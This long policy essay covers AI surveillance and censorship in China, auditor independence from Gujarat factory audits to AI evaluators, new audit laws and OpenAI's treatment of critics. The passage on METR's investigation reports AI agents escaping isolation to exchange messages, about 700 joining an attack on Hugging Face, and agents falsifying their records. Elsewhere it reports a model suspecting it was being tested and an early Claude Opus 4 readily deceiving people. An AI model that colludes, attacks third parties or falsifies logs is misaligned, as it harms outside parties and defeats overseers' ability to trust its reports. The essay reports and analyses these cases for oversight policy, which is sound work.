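The researchers combined three sets of records. They identified 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news reports. They searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 for police and other security bodies. One police department in Heilongjiang, for example, ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people. The third source was the register in which Chinese companies have to record new software.

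Simply comparing prefectures would be unreliable, because a prefecture (usually a city with its surrounding counties) might have more protests and buy more AI for the same reason, such as a fast-growing economy. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to find differences in unrest that arose by chance. They collected data on 18 weather variables, such as rain, thunder and wind speed, and on whether unrest had broken out anywhere else in China that day. A statistical procedure then selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest.

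Weather alone did little to predict unrest. It mattered on days when people elsewhere were already protesting, presumably because a shared grievance could then bring people out and the weather affected where it did. A police department is unlikely to buy facial recognition because of the previous quarter's weather, so if purchases rise after unrest that the weather made more likely, the unrest is probably the cause.

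The table gives the results in standard deviations, with an adjustment for each prefecture's economic output.

| What Beraja and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Police purchases of AI in the quarter after one standard deviation more unrest | +0.20 |
| The same, using only unrest predicted from the weather | +0.38 |
| Police purchases of surveillance cameras in the quarter after one standard deviation more unrest | +0.44 |
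| Unrest when the weather was one standard deviation more favourable to it | +0.92 |
| Change in that weather effect with one standard deviation more police AI | −0.23 |
| Change with one standard deviation more police AI and cameras combined | −0.57 |
| Change with one standard deviation more AI bought by other public bodies | −0.04 (not clearly different from zero) |

Purchases rose only slightly before unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then faded, which is consistent with officials buying in response to the unrest. The weather-based estimate of 0.38 is probably too high. It depends on a random split of the data, and when Beraja and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the result of the simple comparison.

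It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Restive places buy more AI, so they may have more unrest than other places even if the AI is effective. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether favourable weather had a smaller effect where the police already had more AI:

**effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI**

Police AI is measured as the stock at the end of the previous quarter, in standard deviations above the average. In a prefecture with an average stock, a one-standard-deviation improvement in the weather raised unrest by 0.92. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI, the same improvement raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. The estimate is only marginally significant with this adjustment, but somewhat larger and more statistically significant with others.

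AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference to the effect of the weather. This placebo test makes it less likely that the result merely reflects richer or better-run local governments. Past unrest didn't change the effect of the weather either. Cameras alone did not reduce that effect, which suggests that the software matters.

These results describe how sharply unrest rises when conditions favour it. In average weather, one standard deviation more police AI was associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest. The true reduction may be larger, because the places that bought the most police AI were the ones that expected unrest. Still, Martin Beraja's remark in MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* that the technology is "effective in chilling unrest" goes further than this evidence supports.

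A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. An analyst who matches faces on a screen is probably less likely than a patrol officer to know the people being arrested. These hiring changes are some of the only direct evidence for the argument that AI will reduce a ruler's need for people who might refuse an order. The evidence is limited because it covers only new hires, and most of the force stays in place.

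The purchases also helped the industry. Companies that won their first police contract just after a quarter of high unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%. About half of these were for commercial customers. The companies were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than those whose first contract came from another public body in a place with similar unrest. So local police forces that want to control protests are helping to pay for better facial recognition, which other governments can then buy.

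### What the unrest data leave out

Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests; nearly half were threats, such as a threat to boycott, and the rest were demands. All of them come from news reports, so the data omit protests that no outlet reported. If surveillance also frightened witnesses out of talking to reporters, recorded unrest would fall by more than real unrest. Beraja and colleagues found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which they expect censors to treat differently. That similarity is reassuring, but the comparison would not detect fear that reduced reporting of all three.

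Unrest is also a poor measure of organisation. A town could have a strong illegal workers' group and no protests for years, or a riot by people who had never met. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether facial recognition weakens associations. It plausibly does, since people may stop going to meetings if they know cameras can identify everyone who enters the building, but nobody has measured this.

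Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's stability comes mainly from AI. The protests of November 2022 support their caution, because years of spending on surveillance did not prevent them. After a fire in Ürümqi killed ten people, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and many other cities demonstrated against the pandemic lockdowns, and some held up blank sheets of paper. In the following weeks police traced many participants, reportedly through phone location data as well as cameras. The government dropped most of its pandemic restrictions in December, so the protesters may have won, but the protests produced no lasting organisation within China.

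### Which posts the censors removed

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, found that Chinese censors allowed criticism of the government but removed posts that could spur collective action. They built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors reached them, and later checked which ones were gone. They collected about 3.7 million posts from the first half of 2011 on 85 subjects, and analysed a random sample of 127,283.

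Discussion of a subject usually came in bursts. King and colleagues found 87 of these and identified the event behind each. For events that might bring people together, such as a riot or the arrest of a known organiser, the percentage of posts deleted averaged 27 percentage points higher during bursts than outside them. It averaged 1 point lower for government policies and 4 points lower for other news.

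During three such events (the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and a bombing in Fuzhou), censors removed about 80% of posts that took a side, whether they attacked the government or supported it. They removed about 10% of both kinds of posts on the one-child policy, corruption and food prices. Censors left up a post that described a city government in Shaanxi as shameless and said its officials all had mistresses, but removed one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's work on compensation for demolished homes.

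Censors even deleted local posts in support of Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner whom the central government backed, probably because he had founded a group with more than 400 members. They also deleted a false rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation, which had sent crowds to the shops. The two exceptions to the pattern were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they removed all the time.

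The 2011 data could not include posts that websites held back before publication. To measure this censorship too, King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, wrote 1,200 posts of their own and submitted them to 100 websites between April and July 2013. They randomly varied whether a post concerned a collective event and whether it supported the government. A post about a collective event was 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored, depending on the event. Criticism of the government made no clear difference, even where the post named a leader.

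King and colleagues describe the purpose of this censorship as "clipping social ties", a form of atomisation, and conclude that Chinese people are "individually free but collectively in chains". Tocqueville valued newspapers because they put the same thought in front of scattered people at the same time. In 2011, a reader in China could easily find others who despised the local government, but was much less likely to find out that they were meeting outside the town hall. The central government can also benefit from tolerating complaints, because it can learn from them which local officials are making people angry.

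### Challenges to the finding

*Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) questions whether this tolerance was general. Chinese authorities often invite public comment on proposed policies, and their response to criticism they invited is a poor guide to how they treat other criticism. Such invitations could explain why some posts about policy survived. They are a less convincing explanation for the survival of the attack on the Shaanxi officials or of a post that blamed the party for abandoning political reform after Tiananmen.

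*Dilemma of Criticism* describes another explanation from some researchers, who concluded that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its right to rule. Both explanations can be true, especially for different media. A newspaper has some official authority, so a critical article in it may do more damage than the same words from an unknown blogger. King and colleagues studied only social media, and they warn that their method misses self-censorship and the effects of arrests.

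The finding is also old. In September 2013, two months after the experiment ended, China's highest court ruled that people could go to prison for up to three years for a defamatory post that others shared 500 times or viewed 5,000 times. In September 2025 the internet regulator began a two-month campaign against posts that spread hostility or pessimism, including claims that hard work is useless, which have little to do with protest. The experiment is still strong evidence that the censors cared most about collective action in 2013, but the room for individual criticism has probably shrunk since then.

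### Language models in censorship

Censorship in China needed many people in 2013. King and colleagues set up a small Chinese social media site, closed to the public, and asked the software company how to comply with the rules. The company advised hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this they estimated that websites across China employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors, not counting the police and other officials.

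Automation helped little because it relied on keywords. Of the 100 websites in the experiment, 66 automatically held back some posts, and 40% of all posts went into review. But the filters hardly distinguished posts about protests from other posts, and they were slightly more likely to stop praise of the government than criticism. Human readers had to correct the mistakes. A language model can follow an instruction to find posts about a labour dispute even if the writer uses a joke or a pun, so the main technical obstacle in 2013 has largely gone.

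The best-documented censorship involving language models is of the models' own answers. Since August 2023, public AI services in China have had to uphold "core socialist values", and those that could influence opinion have had to register with the authorities. Under official guidance from 2024, developers should keep a list of questions that a model should refuse and check that it refuses at least 95% of them. The model should also refuse no more than 5% of the questions that it should answer, so a developer can't comply by making it refuse everything.

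Jennifer Pan, who worked on both censorship studies, and Xu Xu reported in 2026 that Chinese models refused more political questions than foreign models did and gave shorter, less accurate answers. Someone who gets a short, bland answer from a chatbot may not know that anything is missing, whereas a deleted post may leave a notice.

The evidence that officials use language models to censor what people write is weaker. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of about 133,000 examples, which a security researcher had found in an unsecured database. With it were instructions for a language model to flag sensitive material, giving high priority to pollution, food safety, financial fraud and labour disputes. The newest entries dated from December 2024, and the material referred to "public opinion work", a term the party uses for censorship and propaganda. Somebody therefore built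 at least part of such a system, but nobody has established who, or whether a censor ever used it on real posts.

In February 2025, OpenAI reported closing accounts whose users had worked on sales material and code for a tool that would watch foreign social media for calls to protest about China. The users claimed that the tool's reports went to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents, but OpenAI could not verify this. A year later, it described another closed account, whose user was linked to Chinese law enforcement and had kept notes in ChatGPT on a campaign against critics abroad. OpenAI matched some of the notes to real activity online. This is better evidence of official use, although it concerns harassment outside China more than censorship within it.

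Companies that sell opinion-monitoring software have a reason to exaggerate. Many Chinese local governments announced in early 2025 that they had installed models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, mostly for office work, but these announcements don't show that they used the models on critics. The available evidence makes it likely that language models already do some of the sorting for Chinese censors, but it doesn't show how much they do or how many human readers they have replaced.

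Repeating the 2013 experiment would be the most direct way to find out whether censors now catch more, and whether they still spare individual critics. It would be much harder today, because Chinese platforms have had to check their users' real identities since 2017, so anyone who lent an account to the researchers could be traced.

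## Auditors chosen and paid by those they audit, from Gujarat to AI developers

When a factory owner chooses his own auditor, having many auditors to choose from can make a clean report easier to buy. He needs only one signature, and he can ask around until he finds an auditor willing to give it. The press is harder to buy when there are many outlets, because bribing one of them isn't enough. Vladimiro Montesinos had to pay every widely watched television channel in Peru.

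In most audit markets, the client chooses the auditor. Listed companies hire and pay the accountants who check their books, and companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate those bonds. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when somebody else chooses and pays the auditor. They ran their experiment in Indian factories, but it is relevant to AI because developers also choose most of the outsiders who test their models.

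### Factory audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, ordered the state's more polluting factories to have a yearly audit. An auditor visits the plant three times a year, measures the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The court knew that auditors might be tempted to please their clients, so it made audit teams requalify every two years and stopped any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years running. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its licence.

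These safeguards failed, and the board, the auditors and the plants all said so before the experiment began. The plants still hired the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price many auditors can't have taken all the samples. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

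The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, 240 of them carried on under the old rules, while 233 plants, picked at random, had audits under new ones:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
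- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat readings earned more. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants still audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for dust in chimney gases, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. The auditors had reported a suspicious number of readings just under the limit, where a plant passes without looking unusually clean.

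| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors placed at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings in that range when the colleges repeated them | 19% | 14% |
| How much auditors overstated compliance, across all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants assigned to it by lot than at plants that had hired it. So even if more honest firms volunteered for the new scheme, that doesn't explain the result.

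About six months after the last audit visit, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new rules than in those under the old ones. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to be sure of. The size of the overall reduction depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

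The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many were still over the limit. The board kept its harshest penalties for the dirtiest plants, and in the year before the study it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest reports probably led plants to pollute less because their owners expected the board to act on them.

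### Why nobody can say which change worked

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package because they had too few plants to get a clear answer on each change separately, and because they thought some would do little alone. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still picks him, he has a reason to be lenient so that the plant picks him again. If somebody else picks him but the fee doesn't cover the sampling, he may invent the numbers to save money. Without repeat visits, a plant could bribe the auditor it was randomly assigned.

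Reported pollution under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. Audit firms whose readings had recently been checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, presumably because they now expected checks there too. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else could explain the results. There is stronger evidence against the idea that higher income made auditors honest, since the same firms weren't equally honest at all plants.

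The evidence from Gujarat therefore supports a proposal such as a central fund only if the proposal also changes who picks the auditor and who checks the results. Duflo and colleagues knew of no law that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives in this way. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created a body in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but the companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it didn't.

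### Who lets AI evaluators in

Evaluators depend on AI developers for access even when they take no money from them, because nobody outside the company can examine an unreleased model unless the company provides it. Outsiders can observe at least part of a factory, such as its chimney, without the owner's help.

METR, a non-profit in California that measures what AI models can do on their own, is funded by donations and doesn't charge developers for its assessments. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model deceives its users or developers, has combined grants with commercial work. The UK AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded part of the British government, but no British law requires developers to hand over a model before release. A developer can end its arrangement with any of the three by not inviting them to test the next model. A developer would probably hesitate longer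 before excluding a government body, but ministers can also change what that body does. In February 2025, ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work.

Evaluators also get very little time. METR had about three weeks with early versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in April 2025. Apollo received its first version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, which makes good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo decided it would need substantial new experiments to learn much, and gave no formal assessment. A company can face a crisis if its accountant refuses to sign its accounts, but Anthropic released the model without a formal assessment from Apollo and explained the decision in its system card,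 the safety report published with a new model.

In 2025 Apollo had gone further and advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic published this advice too, and said it had largely fixed the cause in the version it released. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing what Apollo found, but the public learned of it from a document that Anthropic wrote.

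Evaluators have sometimes given up some freedom to publish in return for wider access. When OpenAI gave METR confidential information about GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report before METR could publish it.

### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed account of such a bargain comes from an investigation in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved.

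According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators' first visit to OpenAI's offices lasted two days. OpenAI invited them back to settle their questions about how it had put the data together. When their second private report pointed out gaps, the company invited them back again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. In six days on site, they obtained about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 of the messages and files the agents had exchanged. Few outsiders have seen so much of what happens inside an AI company, and the investigators saw it because they complained and OpenAI responded.

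OpenAI also set the investigation's limits. It chose the dates to be covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators didn't examine how well OpenAI had conducted its own inquiry or whether its planned fixes would work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It allowed thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

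METR responded to this by stating at the top of the report that, apart from removals marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers can't check that, but they would have had a warning if METR had refused to make the statement. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

METR explains in a footnote to the report that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that it didn't want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. METR wants developers to invite it back, much as the auditors in Gujarat wanted plants to rehire them. It is far more open about this than the auditors were, and nothing suggests that it falsified a finding. But a less scrupulous evaluator would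 face the same pressure and probably wouldn't disclose it.

AI made the investigation harder too. Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the work to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI raised its usual usage limits for them, which means at least part of the inquiry ran on the company's own systems. The agents under investigation had also learned to falsify their records. METR found successful falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it small in scale.

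METR has since called for independent investigations that would go further. According to The Decoder, they would examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would fix it. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate without the airline's invitation, and the airline can't edit its report. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting METR, but another developer could choose not to invite anyone after an embarrassing incident.

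### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR began receiving employee-level access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. The company can demand redactions only for certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built.

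These terms address several complaints about the work at OpenAI. The team has no six-day limit, and Anthropic has fixed the categories of secret information in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can complain publicly without revealing the missing text, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains. Other METR researchers who work with Anthropic on separate projects can't see the team's material, which should make leaks less likely.

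METR is the only evaluator with these rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier see less but can publish freely, while those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, is in the lowest tier. Requiring permission makes some sense in its case, since a careless report on biological weapons could do real harm. But Anthropic could also refuse permission for other reasons, and readers may then never learn what the evaluator found.

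Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't remove its examiners, because they are there by law. Fees charged to all the banks fund much of the work, so no examiner depends on a contract with one of them. METR has neither protection. Anthropic invited it and could presumably withdraw the invitation, though doing so just before a critical report would look terrible.

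Even examiners with legal authority can grow too close to a bank. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed inside Goldman Sachs as an examiner, said the New York Fed fired her in 2012 because she refused to soften a finding about Goldman's conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds. But in meetings she secretly recorded, some of her colleagues seemed very reluctant to confront the bank. METR's six staff will share offices with people they probably like and whose goals many of them support. These sympathies may be harder to resist than money because they don't feel like an influence.

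Anthropic has also brought in the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture knows how businesses use AI because it helps them install it, and since December 2025 it has had a partnership to sell services built on Claude. Anthropic's own criteria for independence rule out evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing this business, but the people who run that part of the company would have much more to lose. Anthropic concedes in the same announcement that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, or what embedded evaluators should see and how they should report it.

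### What the laws and pledges require

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent in AI safety and sign the report. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It must also send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to Cooley (2026).

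The ban on fees that depend on the result would stop the crudest kind of deal. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, and can pick a different one the following year. Under Gujarat's old rules, auditors also had to be qualified and could lose their licences, and plants even had to change auditor, but the audits were still mostly worthless. A false reading from a dye works went into a file that hardly anyone read. Illinois has an advantage here because the public will see at least part of each report, so an auditor that passes a developer shortly before a disaster would have to explain itself publicly.

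California has considered two other designs. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have gained some protection from lawsuits. The attorney general would therefore have had to watch for certifiers that sold this valuable protection too easily. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill had become law when Illinois acted in July 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York required independent audits at that point. In Congress, a draft bill would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit developers. DLA Piper (2026) says that developers would still hire these auditors.

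The European Union goes furthest in letting someone other than the developer choose who tests a model. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint its own experts to test it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers. A code of practice explains how developers can comply. Those that sign it agree to use independent evaluators, whom they choose themselves, for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety, but Meta refused to sign.

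The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Each company promises to have internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Their board committees should meet by the end of January 2027.

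| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | What the evaluator sees | Who receives or publishes the findings | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Materials it reasonably needs, under the developer's security rules | The developer publishes a redacted copy; state officials receive the report | Law; audits begin in 2028 |
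| California SB 813 | The developer, from bodies the attorney general approves | Probably the developer | Whatever the approved body requires | The body reports to the state | Not law as of July 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | The audited company, from registered auditors | The audited company | Whatever the two agree | The company receives the report; the state lists the auditors | Not law as of July 2026 |
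| EU rules | The developer; the Commission for its own tests | The developer; the Commission for its own tests | Enough to test the model; the Commission can demand access | The Commission receives the developer's report; the public may get a summary | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| White House Accord | The company | The company | Enough to check the company's controls | A committee of the company's board | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |
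| Anthropic's pledge (METR) | Anthropic | METR's donors, with equipment and offices from Anthropic | Nearly what an employee sees | METR publishes, with limited redactions | Began in October 2026 |
| OpenAI's pledge | OpenAI | Not settled | Similar access, if it matches Anthropic | Not settled | Still a promise in October 2026 |

Only the European Commission's own tests prevent the developer from choosing its evaluator. None of these arrangements includes the whole Gujarat package, although the embedded team at Anthropic sees much more than any factory auditor did.

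The accord could also create demand for easy audits. Six rich companies needed an external auditor within about four weeks of the December meeting, and METR has few staff. Accounting and consulting firms will gladly take the work, and some will do it carefully. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the AI auditors, a problem described in the headline as a "giant loophole". Her firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter standards, so her argument should be treated with care, but the question is still sensible. If AI audits start to sell for less than it costs to test a model properly, that would be an early warning that the auditors are probably doing what Gujarat's did.

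### What developers have reason to hide

Developers give three main reasons for limiting what evaluators see or publish. Each additional person with access gives thieves and foreign intelligence services another way to steal a model. Details of its design and training are very valuable to competitors, and evaluators may work for several companies. A full account of a dangerous ability could help someone use it. Anthropic cites commercial secrecy and harm from malicious readers as reasons it can't publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack repeatedly marks details that OpenAI removed to protect its intellectual property.

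All three are good reasons to keep some details secret. An evaluator can report that a model gave useful help with a pathogen without publishing the instructions. It can also work on the company's computers and keep its team separate from colleagues who deal with competitors, as METR now does at Anthropic. Illinois requires auditors to follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, so a developer there can't claim that any audit would put its secrets at risk.

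Secrecy is a much weaker reason for letting the developer decide who does the testing or whether the conclusion is published. A company worried about theft has a legitimate interest in vetting the people it lets in, but a public body could do the vetting. That body could keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign them by lot, and pay them from a fee on every large developer. Even if only three organisations qualified, drawing lots would stop a developer from dropping the one that had embarrassed it.

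Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with several donors, already have a small pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund, which they set up in 2023 with just over $10 million for independent research. The fund doesn't assign evaluators to developers or secure access for them. Anthropic alone plans to spend at least a hundred times that initial amount on its partnership with Accenture. The Decoder reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders and for a government agency that could block a dangerous model. An honest evaluation would then have consequences of the kind that seem to have mattered in Gujarat, though it would still matter who chose the evaluators.

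Repeat checks would be harder to copy for AI. Two engineers who sample the same pipe should get nearly the same number. Two teams could also compare how often a model helps with a particular kind of cyberattack, or check whether a company ran the tests it described. But they might honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its developers in a situation nobody has tried. Paying evaluators to match a second team on that question would reward them for guessing what the other team thinks. A public body has its own weakness, since whoever appoints its head may be able to dismiss them. President Trump dismissed at least 17 federal inspectors general in January 2025, and a court later found this unlawful but did not reinstate those who sued.

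Researchers whom a developer hasn't invited can test a released model through an ordinary account, but the developer's terms may forbid some of the most useful tests, and the developer can close the account. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, a promise by developers not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and report dangerous flaws responsibly. Developers that sign the European code of practice similarly promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for tests or publications, provided that the evaluators respect users' data, don't disrupt the service and follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws.

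Such a promise would have protected very few people in the cases above. It covers models already on the market, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an internal model that the public could not use. The people who learn about problems with such a model are usually employees or evaluators bound by a confidentiality agreement. They would need a legal right to take their findings to a regulator, whatever the agreement says. Illinois law provides part of this protection by requiring large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and letting covered employees use the attorney general's hotline. However, an outside evaluator may not count as an employee.

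## AI companies and their outside critics

Confidentiality agreements can also keep people quiet after they leave a company. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit papers barred departing staff from ever criticising the company or revealing that they had agreed to this. Staff who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned.

### The exit agreements of 2024

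OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested over several years. Departing staff had 60 days to sign a release or lose even their vested equity. OpenAI also decided who could take part in the occasional sales where staff could cash out their equity, so it could make a former employee's equity almost worthless without taking it back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost his family about 85% of its wealth.

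Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take it back. Within a week of her first report, OpenAI had told former staff that they could keep their equity and had released them from the promise unless it bound both sides.

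OpenAI never carried out the threat, but it could still deter people from speaking to reporters because they couldn't be sure the company wouldn't act on it. The threat ended because one person was willing to accept the loss and a journalist obtained the documents. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, later called this the company's most significant crisis and praised Kokotajlo and the speed of the correction.

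### The subpoenas of 2025

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and now runs a rival, xAI. He sued OpenAI in 2024 over its move away from its original non-profit mission. In counterclaims filed in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) accused him of a campaign of harassment. That accusation gave its lawyers a reason to ask whether he was paying other critics. In an American civil case, lawyers can send a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, to people outside the case without first asking a judge.

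In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought Nathan Calvin a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time staff, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and was campaigning for SB 53, a California bill on frontier AI that legislators were still debating. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that were subpoenaed after criticising OpenAI, as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*.

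Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the nine requests to Encode to show they were reasonable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz copied them into his very critical commentary, *OpenAI #15*.

| What OpenAI asked Encode for | Whose involvement the request was limited to |
|---|---|
| Records of any role in founding Encode, any donations, and any part in an open letter to OpenAI | Musk and his associates |
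| Messages and coordination about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute |
| The name of every funder, with amounts and dates | No limit |
| Everything about OpenAI's governance and structure | No limit |
| Everything about SB 53 or its effect on OpenAI | No limit |
| Everything about Musk's bid for OpenAI, or any other bid | No limit |

Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, so OpenAI's suspicion had at least a weak basis. But the request about SB 53 would have covered Encode's private messages with legislators and with any OpenAI employee who had written to Encode about the bill.

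Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called The Midas Project, received a similar demand at his home in Oklahoma. He said OpenAI wanted, in effect, a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. He wrote that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have said no.

Encode objected in writing and handed over nothing. Calvin says OpenAI never replied, and Kwon said in October that the period for gathering evidence had closed, so no judge decided whether Encode had to comply. In August 2025, a magistrate judge in the main case blocked OpenAI, for the time being, from gathering more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer and any part Meta played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). OpenAI had asked Encode about both subjects.

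Musk lost at trial in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge agreed and dismissed his claims. The jury answered only questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026), so the funding of OpenAI's critics did not affect the verdict. Musk said he would appeal.

### What a legal demand costs the person who receives it

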